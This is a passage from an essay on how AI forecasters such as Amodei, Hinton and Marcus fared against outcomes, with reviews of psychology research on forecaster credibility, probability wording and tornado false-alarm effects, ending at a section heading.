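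By June 2026 Anthropic was producing about eight times as much code as it did in 2021–2025, according to Fortune (2026). The amount of code doesn't measure useful work, since an AI can easily write more code than a task needs.

AI Forecast Ledger marks Amodei's forecast as a miss. Daring Fireball, a technology blog, had saved it for a year expecting to laugh at it, but by March 2026 found that his only mistake was being too facile. Both verdicts are reasonable, because the first is about the deadline and the second is about whether Amodei understood where programming was going. The forecast did little, if any, damage to his reputation. The headline on his October defense simply reported that AI now wrote 90% of Anthropic's code.

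### Powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025, the month of Amodei's forecast about code, Anthropic made a much larger claim in its advice to the White House on AI policy. It expected that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It meant AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Amodei adds in an essay that such a system could work alone on a task for days or weeks, and that its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic often calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

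Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's forecast testable. It argues that powerful AI should, at a minimum, be able to do virtually all AI research and development without human help, and it counts the forecast as failed if AI obviously can't do that by the start of July 2027. Anthropic never attached a probability, and its wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", so Redwood Research assumed it meant about 50%. Redwood Research's own estimate, published in autumn 2025, was 6%.

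A failure would do little to settle who was the better forecaster. It has a 94% chance under Redwood Research's estimate and a 50% chance under Anthropic's, so it would favor Redwood Research by a factor of less than two. A success would favor Anthropic by a factor of more than eight. People will probably still treat a failure as a humiliation for Anthropic, because it wrote "we expect" and never published the 50%.

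Anthropic also published no forecasts for the months in between, apart from Amodei's claim about code. Redwood Research therefore worked backwards from the arrival of powerful AI in March 2027 to estimate what should happen before then.

| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would roughly require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast with AI |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast |
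| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development |

As of December 2026, Anthropic's forecast period has not ended, but the company looks well behind this schedule. In an assessment that autumn, METR found that AI was mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers, and their work would have to change very abruptly for AI to replace them by the end of the year. The staff's estimate of a twelvefold productivity gain would put Anthropic ahead of schedule, but METR gave that figure little weight. The schedule is also Redwood Research's reconstruction, and Anthropic could say it expected a later and steeper rise.

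Redwood Research underestimated progress too. It argued from METR's trend that AI would complete three-hour software tasks about 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR reported that result on 8 May, almost eight months early. A sceptic who is right that a forecast is too aggressive can still underestimate progress in the meantime.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is a modest error for someone who has been forecasting for a decade, but Anthropic made this forecast only about two years before its deadline, so a two-year margin would excuse almost any miss.

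### "Pure fantasy"

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast that AI would make major progress in mathematics. Todd reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of claims that AI will soon match people, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who foresaw the progress of 2026.

By October 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem and claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Mathematicians still have a lot to check, but Marcus's phrase looks bad even if a good share of those results turn out to be wrong.

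How badly Marcus missed depends on the probability he would have given if pressed. If "pure fantasy" meant a 1% chance, his forecast can be compared with Todd's, which gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. Provided the announced solution holds up and both numbers refer to that event, the Brier scores are 0.98 for Marcus and 0.86 for Todd, both of which are terrible. Todd published his number and later called it "woefully off", which makes his error easier to forgive and much easier to learn from.

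Sceptics have also been right. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus publicly offered to bet $1 million that Musk was wrong, but Musk didn't take the bet. AI Forecast Ledger now lists that prediction as a miss, along with Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Anyone who doubted Hinton's forecast about radiologists' jobs or Amodei's about 90% of all code was right too. These successes get less attention, partly because nothing visible happens when a sceptic is right. Marcus's own miss doesn't seem to have hurt his reputation much either, and the press was still quoting him in September 2026 on whether the newest models count as AGI.

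### Tetlock's catalogue of defences

Many of these replies resemble defences that the psychologist Philip Tetlock catalogued in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his study of two decades of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. After a forecast had come due, he went back to some of the experts and asked how far they agreed with various explanations of the result. Four of the defences are relevant to AI.

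| Defence | What the expert argues | Nearest case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right but early | It is still going to happen | Hinton's "way early" |
| Almost right | It very nearly happened | Amodei on code at Anthropic |
| An outside shock | Something unforeseeable got in the way | Open to Anthropic if AI companies slow down on purpose |
| The safer mistake | Erring in the other direction would have been worse | Preparing for powerful AI too soon |

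Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed with such defences much more than experts whose forecasts had come true. The tendency was strongest among those who explained the world through one big idea. An expert who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could say he was almost right, since the separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point. But in related work, Tetlock found that experts who had correctly predicted that something wouldn't happen rarely conceded that they had almost been wrong.

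This shows that experts demand less evidence for an excuse when they need one, so an audience should ask whether a forecaster would accept the same excuse from a rival. The defences may still be true. The Quebec vote, for example, really was close.

Tetlock also found that more famous experts tended to be less accurate. He thought this was because journalists like confident people with a simple story, and such people forecast worse than those who qualify their claims. Hinton's remark fits this pattern well, as does the way people dropped "it might be ten years" when they repeated it. But the finding is about averages among political experts, and it doesn't mean that fame makes a particular AI researcher wrong.

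Hinton and Amodei also use a defence that none of these four quite covers, which is to narrow the claim afterwards. Hinton says that he meant only image analysis, and Amodei defends the 90% figure for his own company and some others. Hinton's version is plausible, because he said that deep learning would "do better" and only implied that the jobs would disappear. Amodei's is weaker, because his quoted remarks don't limit the forecast to Anthropic or its partners.

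Hinton can't defend his forecast as the safer mistake, because following his advice would have made the shortage of radiologists worse. Anthropic has a stronger case for that defence. Redwood Research thought powerful AI by early 2027 very unlikely, yet still considered a 6% chance very concerning and believed society was badly underprepared. But that is a reason to prepare, which someone can give while stating the probability as 6%, so it doesn't justify Anthropic's writing "we expect".

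Calling a forecast "right but early" is fair when the delay wouldn't have changed what people should have done. In 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It counted the prediction as a miss, but the spending happened later, and an investor or official who had prepared for it wouldn't have gone far wrong. The delay mattered more for a medical student considering radiology in 2016, because whether AI replaced radiologists in 2021 or 2031 made a difference of ten years of well-paid work.

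The defence also needs a new date, because without one it can never be proved wrong. Hinton's factor of three gives one, at least for reading scans. Todd suggests a similar correction for the heads of AI companies, whose six-month forecasts he would have read as six to 18 months. If Anthropic's two-year forecast took three times as long to come true, powerful AI would arrive around the end of 2030. That would still be sooner than many experts expect, and Anthropic could reasonably claim some credit for the direction, but people who had planned for early 2027 would have good reason to complain.

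### Public scorecards

Several websites now keep records of AI predictions, and their results look very different.

| | AI Forecast Ledger, September 2026 | State of AI Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose claims | Well-known people's "loudest" predictions | Its own |
| Deadlines | From 2021 into the 2030s | About one year |
| Settled | 5 | 69 |
| Full hits | 1 (20%) | 33 (48%) |
| Who grades | The site, with two AI models checking the verdicts | The report's own authors |

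The gap is weak evidence of who forecasts better. With only five settled claims, the ledger's 20% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The score would also rise to 60%, or three hits in five, if we graded two claims more generously, by judging Hinton on whether AI can beat radiologists at reading some kinds of scan and by accepting Amodei's word about code at Anthropic a month late.

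Choosing the most prominent claims over-represents people who promise a lot very soon. The order in which claims settle adds to this bias. Suppose ten people predict that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2025, 2026 and so on up to 2034, and it arrives in 2030. At the end of 2027 the record shows three misses and no hits. When the milestone arrives, the five people with deadlines from 2030 onwards all get a hit, bringing the record to five in ten. The person who said 2034 gets the same credit as the person who said 2030, although her deadline was four years later. This kind of record can count a forecast as wrong only for being too early. Audits made partway through the year, like Todd's, have the opposite bias.

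The State of AI Report makes a fixed batch of predictions each year with short deadlines, so it can't leave out the failed ones later. It can still choose what to predict. Counting partial successes as half, it did best on what companies would do, with 75%, and worst on investment and geopolitics, with 38% each, so it could raise its score by predicting fewer mergers. The score also depends on how partial successes are counted. Of the ten predictions in the 2025 edition, two came true, five were partly right and three failed, which gives 20% if partial successes count as zero and 45% if they count as half.

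Like Hinton, the report attributes its misses mainly to timing, but it still counts them as misses because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". It also argues that its 48% success rate is better than it looks, because many of its predictions were about unlikely events. That could well be true, but the report publishes no probabilities, and 48% would be excellent if each event had been 10% likely and poor if each had been 80% likely.

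Bets avoid some of this, because both sides have to agree on the terms in advance. The ledger credits its only hit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, for predicting in a bet with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But when Christiano wrote up their positions in 2022, Yudkowsky had committed only to a chance above 16%, and Christiano to one below 8%. At 16% and 8%, the medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. That counts in his favor, but by much less than scoring it as a hit for him and a miss for Christiano would suggest.

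## Experiments on how a forecaster's credibility survives an error

Hinton's reputation survived a badly wrong forecast about radiologists, and it's hard to say exactly why. He was famous, he admitted the mistake, and his main error was about hospitals rather than AI. Psychologists can separate possible causes like these in experiments, which a single real case doesn't allow. They show several groups the same forecast, changing one detail between groups, then tell everyone the outcome and ask how much they now trust the forecaster.

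The forecasts in these experiments were about topics such as lava flows, share prices and vaccines. Applying the results to AI assumes that people judge AI forecasters in much the same way. They may not, because many people who read about AI timelines have already taken a side, whereas nobody has an earlier opinion of an invented volcanologist.

### Words and numbers when the unlikely happens

An expert can describe the same small chance as "unlikely" or as "20%", and the choice affects the expert's credibility if the event then happens. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told 291 people about a volcanic eruption. Depending on the group, an expert said it was "unlikely" that the lava would travel 3.5 km, gave a "20% likelihood", or used both, with either the word or the number first. People rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness on five-point scales, then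 did so again after learning that the lava had gone past 3.5 km.

The expert lost credibility in every group. The loss was smallest when the expert gave only a number and largest when the expert gave only a word, and the wording explained about 8% of the variation in losses. In a second experiment, in which 243 people read about a flood or a forest fire, a range of 10–30% protected the expert's credibility as well as 20% did. A third, with 246 people, found no reliable difference between 20%, 15–25% and 10–30%. Experts apparently lose no more credibility by giving a range than by giving a single number.

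The researchers put the word "erroneous" in quotation marks when they describe these forecasts, because an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Anyone who calls a 70% forecast wrong because the event didn't happen has taken "70%" to mean "yes", as with the 72% forecast of a Clinton victory. The outcome is still some evidence about the forecaster, though.

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a forecaster is careful, meaning that the events she puts at 20% happen 20% of the time. If she is careless, they happen half the time. After one such event happens, the reader's confidence that she is careful should be

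$$\frac{0.8\times0.2}{0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.5}=\frac{0.16}{0.26}\approx 62\%.$$

Some loss of trust is therefore reasonable, but it shouldn't depend on the wording unless the wording gave people a different idea of the probability.

Jenkins and colleagues describe experiments in which people saw a chart of possible floods and completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance beyond anything on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant a 0% chance. If people understand the word that way, they have good reason to judge a forecaster harshly when an "unlikely" event happens.

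The researchers prefer an explanation based on what they call directionality, whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or not happening. Teigen (2025), who introduced the idea, illustrates it with two forecasters. One says it is possible that the oil price will reach $20, and the other says it is "not quite certain". Most people would take the second phrase to mean a higher probability, yet it makes them think about the price not reaching $20.

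In *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, Jenkins and Harris (2018) gave 436 people forecasts of a flood to test how an error affects a forecaster's credibility. Each phrase below is listed with the average probability that people in pilot studies took it to mean.

| Phrase | Understood as | Draws attention to | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "small chance" | 30.5% | the flood | flood came |
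| "doubtful" | 25% | no flood | flood came |
| "good chance" | 80% | the flood | no flood |
| "not entirely definite" | 70% | no flood | no flood |

People thought the expert less correct when the phrase had pointed the wrong way. But only "good chance" reliably reduced the expert's credibility, compared with "not entirely definite". "Doubtful" and "small chance" showed no clear difference in credibility, which is a problem for the theory because it was meant to explain why a word like "unlikely" is so damaging. Jenkins and Harris suggest that "small chance" is ambiguous. The phrases also differ a little in meaning. If an event doesn't happen, someone who said 80% was further off than someone who said 70%, so part of the harsher judgment may have been fair.

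The later published version, Jenkins and Harris (2020), reports the same pattern in a second experiment, where the expected outcome occurred. A forecaster can apparently lose credibility by pointing toward the wrong outcome, even when the more likely one occurs.

In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) ran a fuller test with 258 people and then with 601. A financial adviser said that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave the chance as about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in the second experiment). Participants imagined acting on the forecast, learned what the stock had done, and rated the adviser. The differences below are in standard deviations.

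| Forecast and outcome | More credible wording | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance, stock rose | Number | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Low chance, stock fell | Word | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| High chance, either outcome | No reliable difference | | |

These results complicate Jenkins and colleagues' advice to use numbers for unlikely events. If an adviser's 20% forecasts are well calibrated, "unlikely" earns higher ratings than the number four times in five. With the first experiment's figures, its average advantage is 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.96, or about 0.45 standard deviations. With the second experiment's figures and a 25% chance, the advantage is about 0.15. This arithmetic is rough, but it suggests that an expert who cared only about average ratings would say "unlikely". Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, observe that probability words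 can be "face-saving" for the person who uses them.

The best argument for numerical forecasts is that participants found them clearer about the probability itself. They also do better for an expert's credibility just after a disaster, which may be when the expert needs it most. Collins and Mandel suggest giving forecasts as numbers and giving advice separately, with reasons.

Collins and Mandel also found that people judged the adviser largely by the advice they thought they had heard. The adviser never told anyone to buy or not to buy, but "unlikely" sounds like a recommendation against buying. Once they allowed for how clear the implied recommendation was and whether it turned out well, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is the basis of the Brier score, had almost no remaining connection with credibility. This may be one reason people still bring up Hinton's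 forecast, since he gave his advice openly and following it would have done harm.

Stating a high probability as a number did not protect a forecaster's credibility after an error. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2017), in *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, had also found that format mattered only for low probabilities. If these results carry over, writing "70%" would not have protected Anthropic's credibility much more than writing that it expected powerful AI by early 2027. Most readers don't score forecasts, though a number would let those who do score this one properly.

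In the volcano, flood and fire experiments, the forecast's wording affected people's ratings more than their decisions. After the lava arrived, people were more inclined to evacuate next time, whichever wording they had seen. After the floods and fires, they were willing to pay more for insurance, and wording had no overall effect on this. These decisions are weak evidence about trust, because anyone who has just read about a flood may want insurance. But they give little reason to think that a badly worded forecast makes people ignore the next one.

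### Confidence before and after anyone checks

People choosing between two forecasters tend to pick the more confident one. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two invented financial advisers. One gave moderate and fairly well calibrated probabilities that various stocks would rise, and the other was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks, yet two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident one.

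The students thought the overconfident adviser knew more. In the third experiment, confidence also affected how many correct calls they believed each adviser had made. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen suggested in 2001 that extreme probabilities might also appeal to people because they separate the possible outcomes more sharply, according to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013). A 90% chance of rain is a clearer reason to take an umbrella than a 55% chance. Preferring such forecasts makes sense if the forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones, but a forecaster who can't may also say 90%.

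Some of the preference doesn't depend on how sure the forecaster is. *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015) describes work by Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince in which people thought a 70% forecast more accurate than a 30% one. In a match between two teams, a 30% chance for Team A is a 70% chance for Team B, so the two numbers express equal confidence. But people focus on the team that the forecast mentions, and the higher number makes the forecaster look better. Bagchi and Ince suggest that pundits may want to draw attention to their higher forecasts.

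Confident people lose more credibility than less confident people when others learn they made a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney and colleagues (2007) compared two witnesses to a car accident. According to The Psychologist, participants at first believed the confident witness more, but found the less confident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments that credibility depends on whether people "were justified in believing what they believed".

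Sah and colleagues tested this by asking 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with a chance to win prizes. An adviser, who had supposedly seen full-length photographs, gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for modest ones. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong.

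The last column below, which is not from the experiment, shows how likely the adviser's record would be if the adviser's stated confidence were exactly right.

| Adviser | Credibility out of 5 | Chance of such a record |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, right five times | 4.00 | 77% |
| Modest, right five times | 3.67 | 0.2% |
| Modest, wrong five times | 2.84 | 17% |
| Confident, wrong five times | 2.23 | 1 in 3 million |

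People mostly wanted an adviser who was right, which is reasonable if they have five more photographs to judge. Sah and colleagues take the results to mean that people reward calibration, and the confident adviser did gain more from being right and lose more from being wrong. But the modest adviser who was always right was very badly calibrated, and people still rated him far above the modest adviser whose errors were roughly what he had led them to expect.

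Participants could revise each guess after hearing the advice, which showed how much they used it. On average, they moved their guesses 84% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was accurate and 54% when the adviser was inaccurate. The adviser's confidence made no reliable difference.

In the second experiment, with 377 people, some participants got no information about the adviser's accuracy. They moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's advice and 60% of the way towards a modest one's. Other participants could give up one lottery ticket to learn whether the adviser had been right. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did so, compared with 53% of those with a modest one. Confidence therefore made advisers more persuasive and people less likely to check them.

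AI forecasts with distant dates resemble the condition without feedback. A forecast of AGI by 2040 can't be proved wrong for years, and readers who want to check the forecaster's earlier record have to look it up. Tetlock's finding that famous experts tended to forecast worse makes more sense when checking a forecaster's record takes effort.

People don't always lose credibility when others discover they were overconfident. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed nonverbally, such as through a person's manner. Meikle says in Mendoza College of Business' *Research* (2018) that candidates who had expressed too much confidence nonverbally "remained the most trusted and desirable choice" after people found out. One plausible reason is that a confident manner contains no claim that anybody can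 later hold against the speaker. A company head speaking on stage can have that advantage over someone who publishes a written forecast.

People may also forgive a wrong forecast because it was bold. In McKenzie and Amin's *When wrong predictions provide more support than right ones*, participants often gave more credit for a bold prediction that failed than for a timid one that came true. Extra credit makes sense for correctly predicting something rare, since most rival theories would have missed it. It is harder to defend when the prediction fails, unless the prediction came close. Someone who forecasts snow in Madrid in May and gets a freak hailstorm arguably foresaw something that a person who forecast "mild weather" did not. The same reasoning might help someone whose detailed AI scenario is partly wrong.

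### Uncertain advice and vague advice

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons doubted the common view that people's preference for confident advisers proves they dislike uncertainty, because many experiments compare an adviser who gives a definite answer with one who says little more than "I'm not sure". The second adviser expresses uncertainty but also sounds less competent.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They disliked advisers who were "not sure", but not those who gave a range, stated a probability or said one outcome was "more likely" than another. People also disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably", an exception mentioned in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better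 Than Overconfidence*. When people chose directly between advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty.

In a later set of studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between an adviser's numerical forecast and their own. In all but one of the studies, people were at least somewhat more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true answer with a stated probability. In some of the studies the difference was too small to be reliable, so the safer conclusion is that adding a range doesn't make people less likely to choose the adviser's forecast.

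These findings conflict less with Price and Stone's than they seem to. The moderate adviser in Price and Stone's study also gave probabilities and still lost to the overconfident one, but the students were comparing two sets of probabilities, one of which looked more decisive. Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with advice that admitted no uncertainty. Comparing the two bodies of research, Rude (2023) thinks the difference may lie in what kind of uncertainty people see in the question. An adviser looks ignorant when unsure of a fact that experts ought to know, but not when giving odds on a coin toss.

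*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think more reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. An adviser can also look more expert by being very sure of some forecasts and much less sure of others, even if that lowers their average confidence. Such variation is a good sign, since a person who is equally certain about everything probably isn't distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

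The grammar of a statement of uncertainty can also affect how much people trust it. Juanchich (2024) cites research by Erik Løhre and Teigen in which people trusted "it is very uncertain" more than "I am very uncertain", except when an expert was speaking. An AI researcher who says "I don't know when AGI will come" may therefore lose less credibility than a politician who says the same. Yudkowsky's defense of "I don't know" as an answer to Cotra's dates fits that exception.

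### Admitting uncertainty in advance

A stated probability might also help a forecaster lose less credibility when a forecast goes wrong. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested this in 2012 with three experiments in which participants ran a road maintenance company. Each participant saw forecasts of the overnight low temperature and decided whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty for icy roads. Some also saw the uncertainty in the forecast.

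The right decision often depends on a small probability. If salt costs $1,000 and an unsalted icy road costs $6,000, salting saves money on average whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. A manager who follows that rule will often salt on nights when the road doesn't freeze. Those nights look like the forecaster's mistakes if the forecast gave only a single temperature, but they look normal if it gave a 20% chance of ice.

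Participants whose forecasts included uncertainty information made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. When Joslyn and LeClerc made the forecasts less accurate, participants without this information became reluctant to act, and having it reduced that reluctance. This is stronger evidence than a rating after one invented disaster, because participants made repeated decisions and saw the results. But they were playing a game, and field studies are needed to test whether people respond to real storm warnings in the same way.

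Stating uncertainty seems to help in health advice too. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) describes an experiment by Dries and colleagues on an invented Covid-19 vaccine. A health authority said there was no apparent link between the vaccine and heart inflammation. Some people were told this without qualification, while others were told it was uncertain, with or without a reason, such as the small number of people who had received the vaccine. New evidence then showed the statement was wrong. Dries and colleagues found that admitting uncertainty beforehand protected the authority against a loss of trust.

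The effect of a forecast's precision is less clear. Jenkins and colleagues report an older experiment on the risk of a terrorist attack, in which people blamed a forecaster less after a bad outcome if the forecast had been a range instead of a single percentage. Their own experiments on floods and fires found no such benefit. *Children's and adults' interpretation of communicated probabilities*, a doctoral thesis, describes five experiments that found no evidence that people hold a speaker more responsible for being accurate when the speaker gives a more precise probability. People seemed instead to reward predictions that suggested the speaker wished them well.

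These results support giving an AI forecast a probability or a range before its target date, but not adding a range afterwards. Amodei's "plus or minus a year or two" could have protected the credibility of Anthropic's forecast if Anthropic had included it in March 2025, but it is much less convincing as a later addition.

### Whether trust falls faster than it rises

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He had students rate how much imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers, and they rated bad news as changing it more than good news. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found something similar with advisers in 2000. Their participants answered factual questions with an adviser's help. They formed opinions of the advisers quickly, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain.

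Later research put limits on the claim. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon studied genetically modified food in Britain and found that people's existing attitudes affected how they took good and bad news. Mathew White and Richard Eiser found that the asymmetry also depended on how specific the news was and how dangerous the hazard. An AI forecast that comes true a year late is much milder bad news than a nuclear accident, which is close to the worst case because it can outweigh decades of safe operation.

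The weight-guessing experiment allows a rough check of the asymmetry because Sah and colleagues had some participants rate advisers without knowing the advisers' accuracy. Those ratings can serve as a baseline.

| Adviser | Accuracy unknown | Right five times | Wrong five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.54 | 4.41 (+0.87) | 2.39 (−1.15) |
| Modest | 3.20 | 4.27 (+1.07) | 2.98 (−0.22) |

The confident adviser lost more by being wrong than he gained by being right, as Slovic would expect. The modest adviser gained much more by being right than he lost by being wrong. Only about 30 people contributed to each rating of an adviser with a known record, and the ratings being compared came from different people, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the results suggest that how fast trust falls depends on what the forecaster had claimed.

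Good reasoning would also produce some asymmetry. In the earlier example, a reader who was 80% sure that a forecaster was careful should drop to about 62% if an event she had put at 20% happens, but rise only to about 86% if it doesn't. The rise is smaller because an outcome that nearly everybody expected carries little information. The drop is less likely than the rise, so the reader's average level of trust stays at 80%.

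Forecasters who warn of unlikely disasters gain a little trust each time nothing happens and lose a lot when a disaster occurs that they had given too low a probability. Some of these sharp losses are fair, but people who know the outcome tend to exaggerate how foreseeable it was, which probably makes the loss larger than it should be.

### When the forecaster changes the number

Most AI forecasters revise their forecasts rather than wait until the deadline to be proved wrong, so readers can compare the old number with the new one. Collins, in *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making*, describes research showing that the old number affects how people interpret the new one, even though in principle only the latest should matter to someone deciding what to do. For example, a 30% chance of rain means something different to people if it has risen from 20% than if it has fallen from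 40%.

In 2015, Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Teigen found a likely reason, which they called the trend effect. When people learn that an expert has raised or lowered a forecast, they extrapolate from the change and expect the next revision to go in the same direction.

A good forecaster's revisions shouldn't have a predictable direction. If she says 60% today but expects to say 70% next month, she already has a reason to say more than 60%. Writing $p_t$ for the probability she gives today to some event by a fixed date, her own expectation of her next forecast should satisfy

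$$E[p_{t+1}]=p_t .$$

Readers who project the trend are therefore assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that the forecaster reacts too slowly, and sometimes they are right. Metaculus's median date for AGI has moved decades earlier since 2020. Slow reactions would produce a long run of changes in one direction, but so could a run of surprising news. The rule also applies only to a probability with a fixed deadline, not to a median date, which can drift later as time passes.

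These revision experiments measure how likely the event seems more than whether the forecaster loses credibility by changing the number. A reader could easily confuse the two. Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2028 to 2030, and then his group raised its estimate of how closely events were keeping pace with AI 2027. Someone who saw only the first change might have expected 2032 next and concluded that the whole forecast was failing.

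## Tornado false alarms, and the charge that AI warnings are false alarms

Experiments record what people say about a forecaster who was wrong, but rarely show whether those people would ignore the next warning when a storm was coming. American tornado warnings are a harder test because about three in four are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. If people stop listening after false alarms, the effect should be visible there. Critics of AI safety advocates say the public is already ignoring the advocates' warnings because of past false alarms.

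### Deaths, trust and shelter

The best evidence that false alarms do harm comes from casualty records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a comparable tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The effect remained whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. But the study doesn't show how people responded to warnings, and areas with many false alarms might be more dangerous for some other reason that the analysis didn't account for.

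Lost trust could explain the deaths. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter after an imaginary warning. Their 2013 conference paper with the same title describes an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, which they matched with warning records. The distrust might come first, though, since someone who already dislikes the agency may remember more of its mistakes.

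In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes, between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had actually done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. By the published coefficients, ten extra percentage points of false alarms cut the odds of taking any action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing by about 39%.

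The people Trainor and colleagues interviewed hadn't noticed many false alarms. Almost two thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the true ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. People's impressions of the frequency also didn't predict what they did. It's hard to see how false alarms could make people complacent if they didn't notice them. The result may be a fluke of the sample, because 804 people in 17 places give only about 17 false-alarm ratios to compare. A few harmless-looking storms in places that happened to have high ratios could produce the pattern. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution, and their response rate was only 11%.

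In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on tornado warnings. In the summer of 2016 they surveyed about 4,000 people online in twelve southeastern states and used zip codes to match them with five years of warning records. On average, respondents put the frequency of false alarms at 39 on a scale of 0 to 100. The actual share of warnings that were false alarms in their counties averaged 87% to 88%, and its correlation with respondents' estimates was practically zero. The actual share didn't predict whether people had acted on a warning, but those who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to have acted.

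| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio | Deaths and injuries | More false alarms, more casualties |
| Ripberger and colleagues | People's impressions | Trust, and what people say they would do | More perceived errors, less trust and less willingness to act |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual ratio | What people say they did | More false alarms, less action |
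| Trainor and colleagues | People's impressions | What people say they did | No clear effect |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual ratio | What people say they did | No clear effect |
| Lim and colleagues | People's impressions | What people say they did | More perceived false alarms, slightly more action |

Some of these studies disagree because they measured different things, but that can't explain why Trainor and Lim conflict on the effect of the actual false alarm ratio, since both used county records and reported behavior. Working back from their published figures, Trainor's data suggest that a ratio ten percentage points higher reduces the odds of acting by 6% to 29%. Lim's data suggest a reduction of at most 3% in one pair of surveys and at most 6% in the other, and possibly none, so the two results barely overlap. Trainor's team asked about a storm a few weeks old, while Lim's asked about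 warnings that people might have partly forgotten, which could account for part of the difference.

The findings about people's impressions are easier to explain. As Trainor and colleagues point out, nobody announces afterwards that a warning was a false alarm, so people have to guess. The southeastern counties averaged about 13 warnings in five years, so one more or one fewer tornado changes the false alarm ratio by about eight percentage points. Hardly any resident could notice that difference. The surveys also asked how *frequent* false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. Someone who takes shelter and has gone down to the basement for six false alarms has good reason to call them frequent.

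Other research is mixed. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, the reverse of their own result. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a short briefing, accepts that warnings lose some of their effect over time when many are false, and recommends that agencies be open with the public. False alarms probably do some harm, given the casualty figures, but people seem far more forgiving than the villagers in the fable. People in the Southeast rated their warnings about 65 out of 100 for accuracy, though about seven in eight are wrong. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow the next warning, while 38% said they would second-guess it.

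### Fewer false alarms, more unwarned tornadoes

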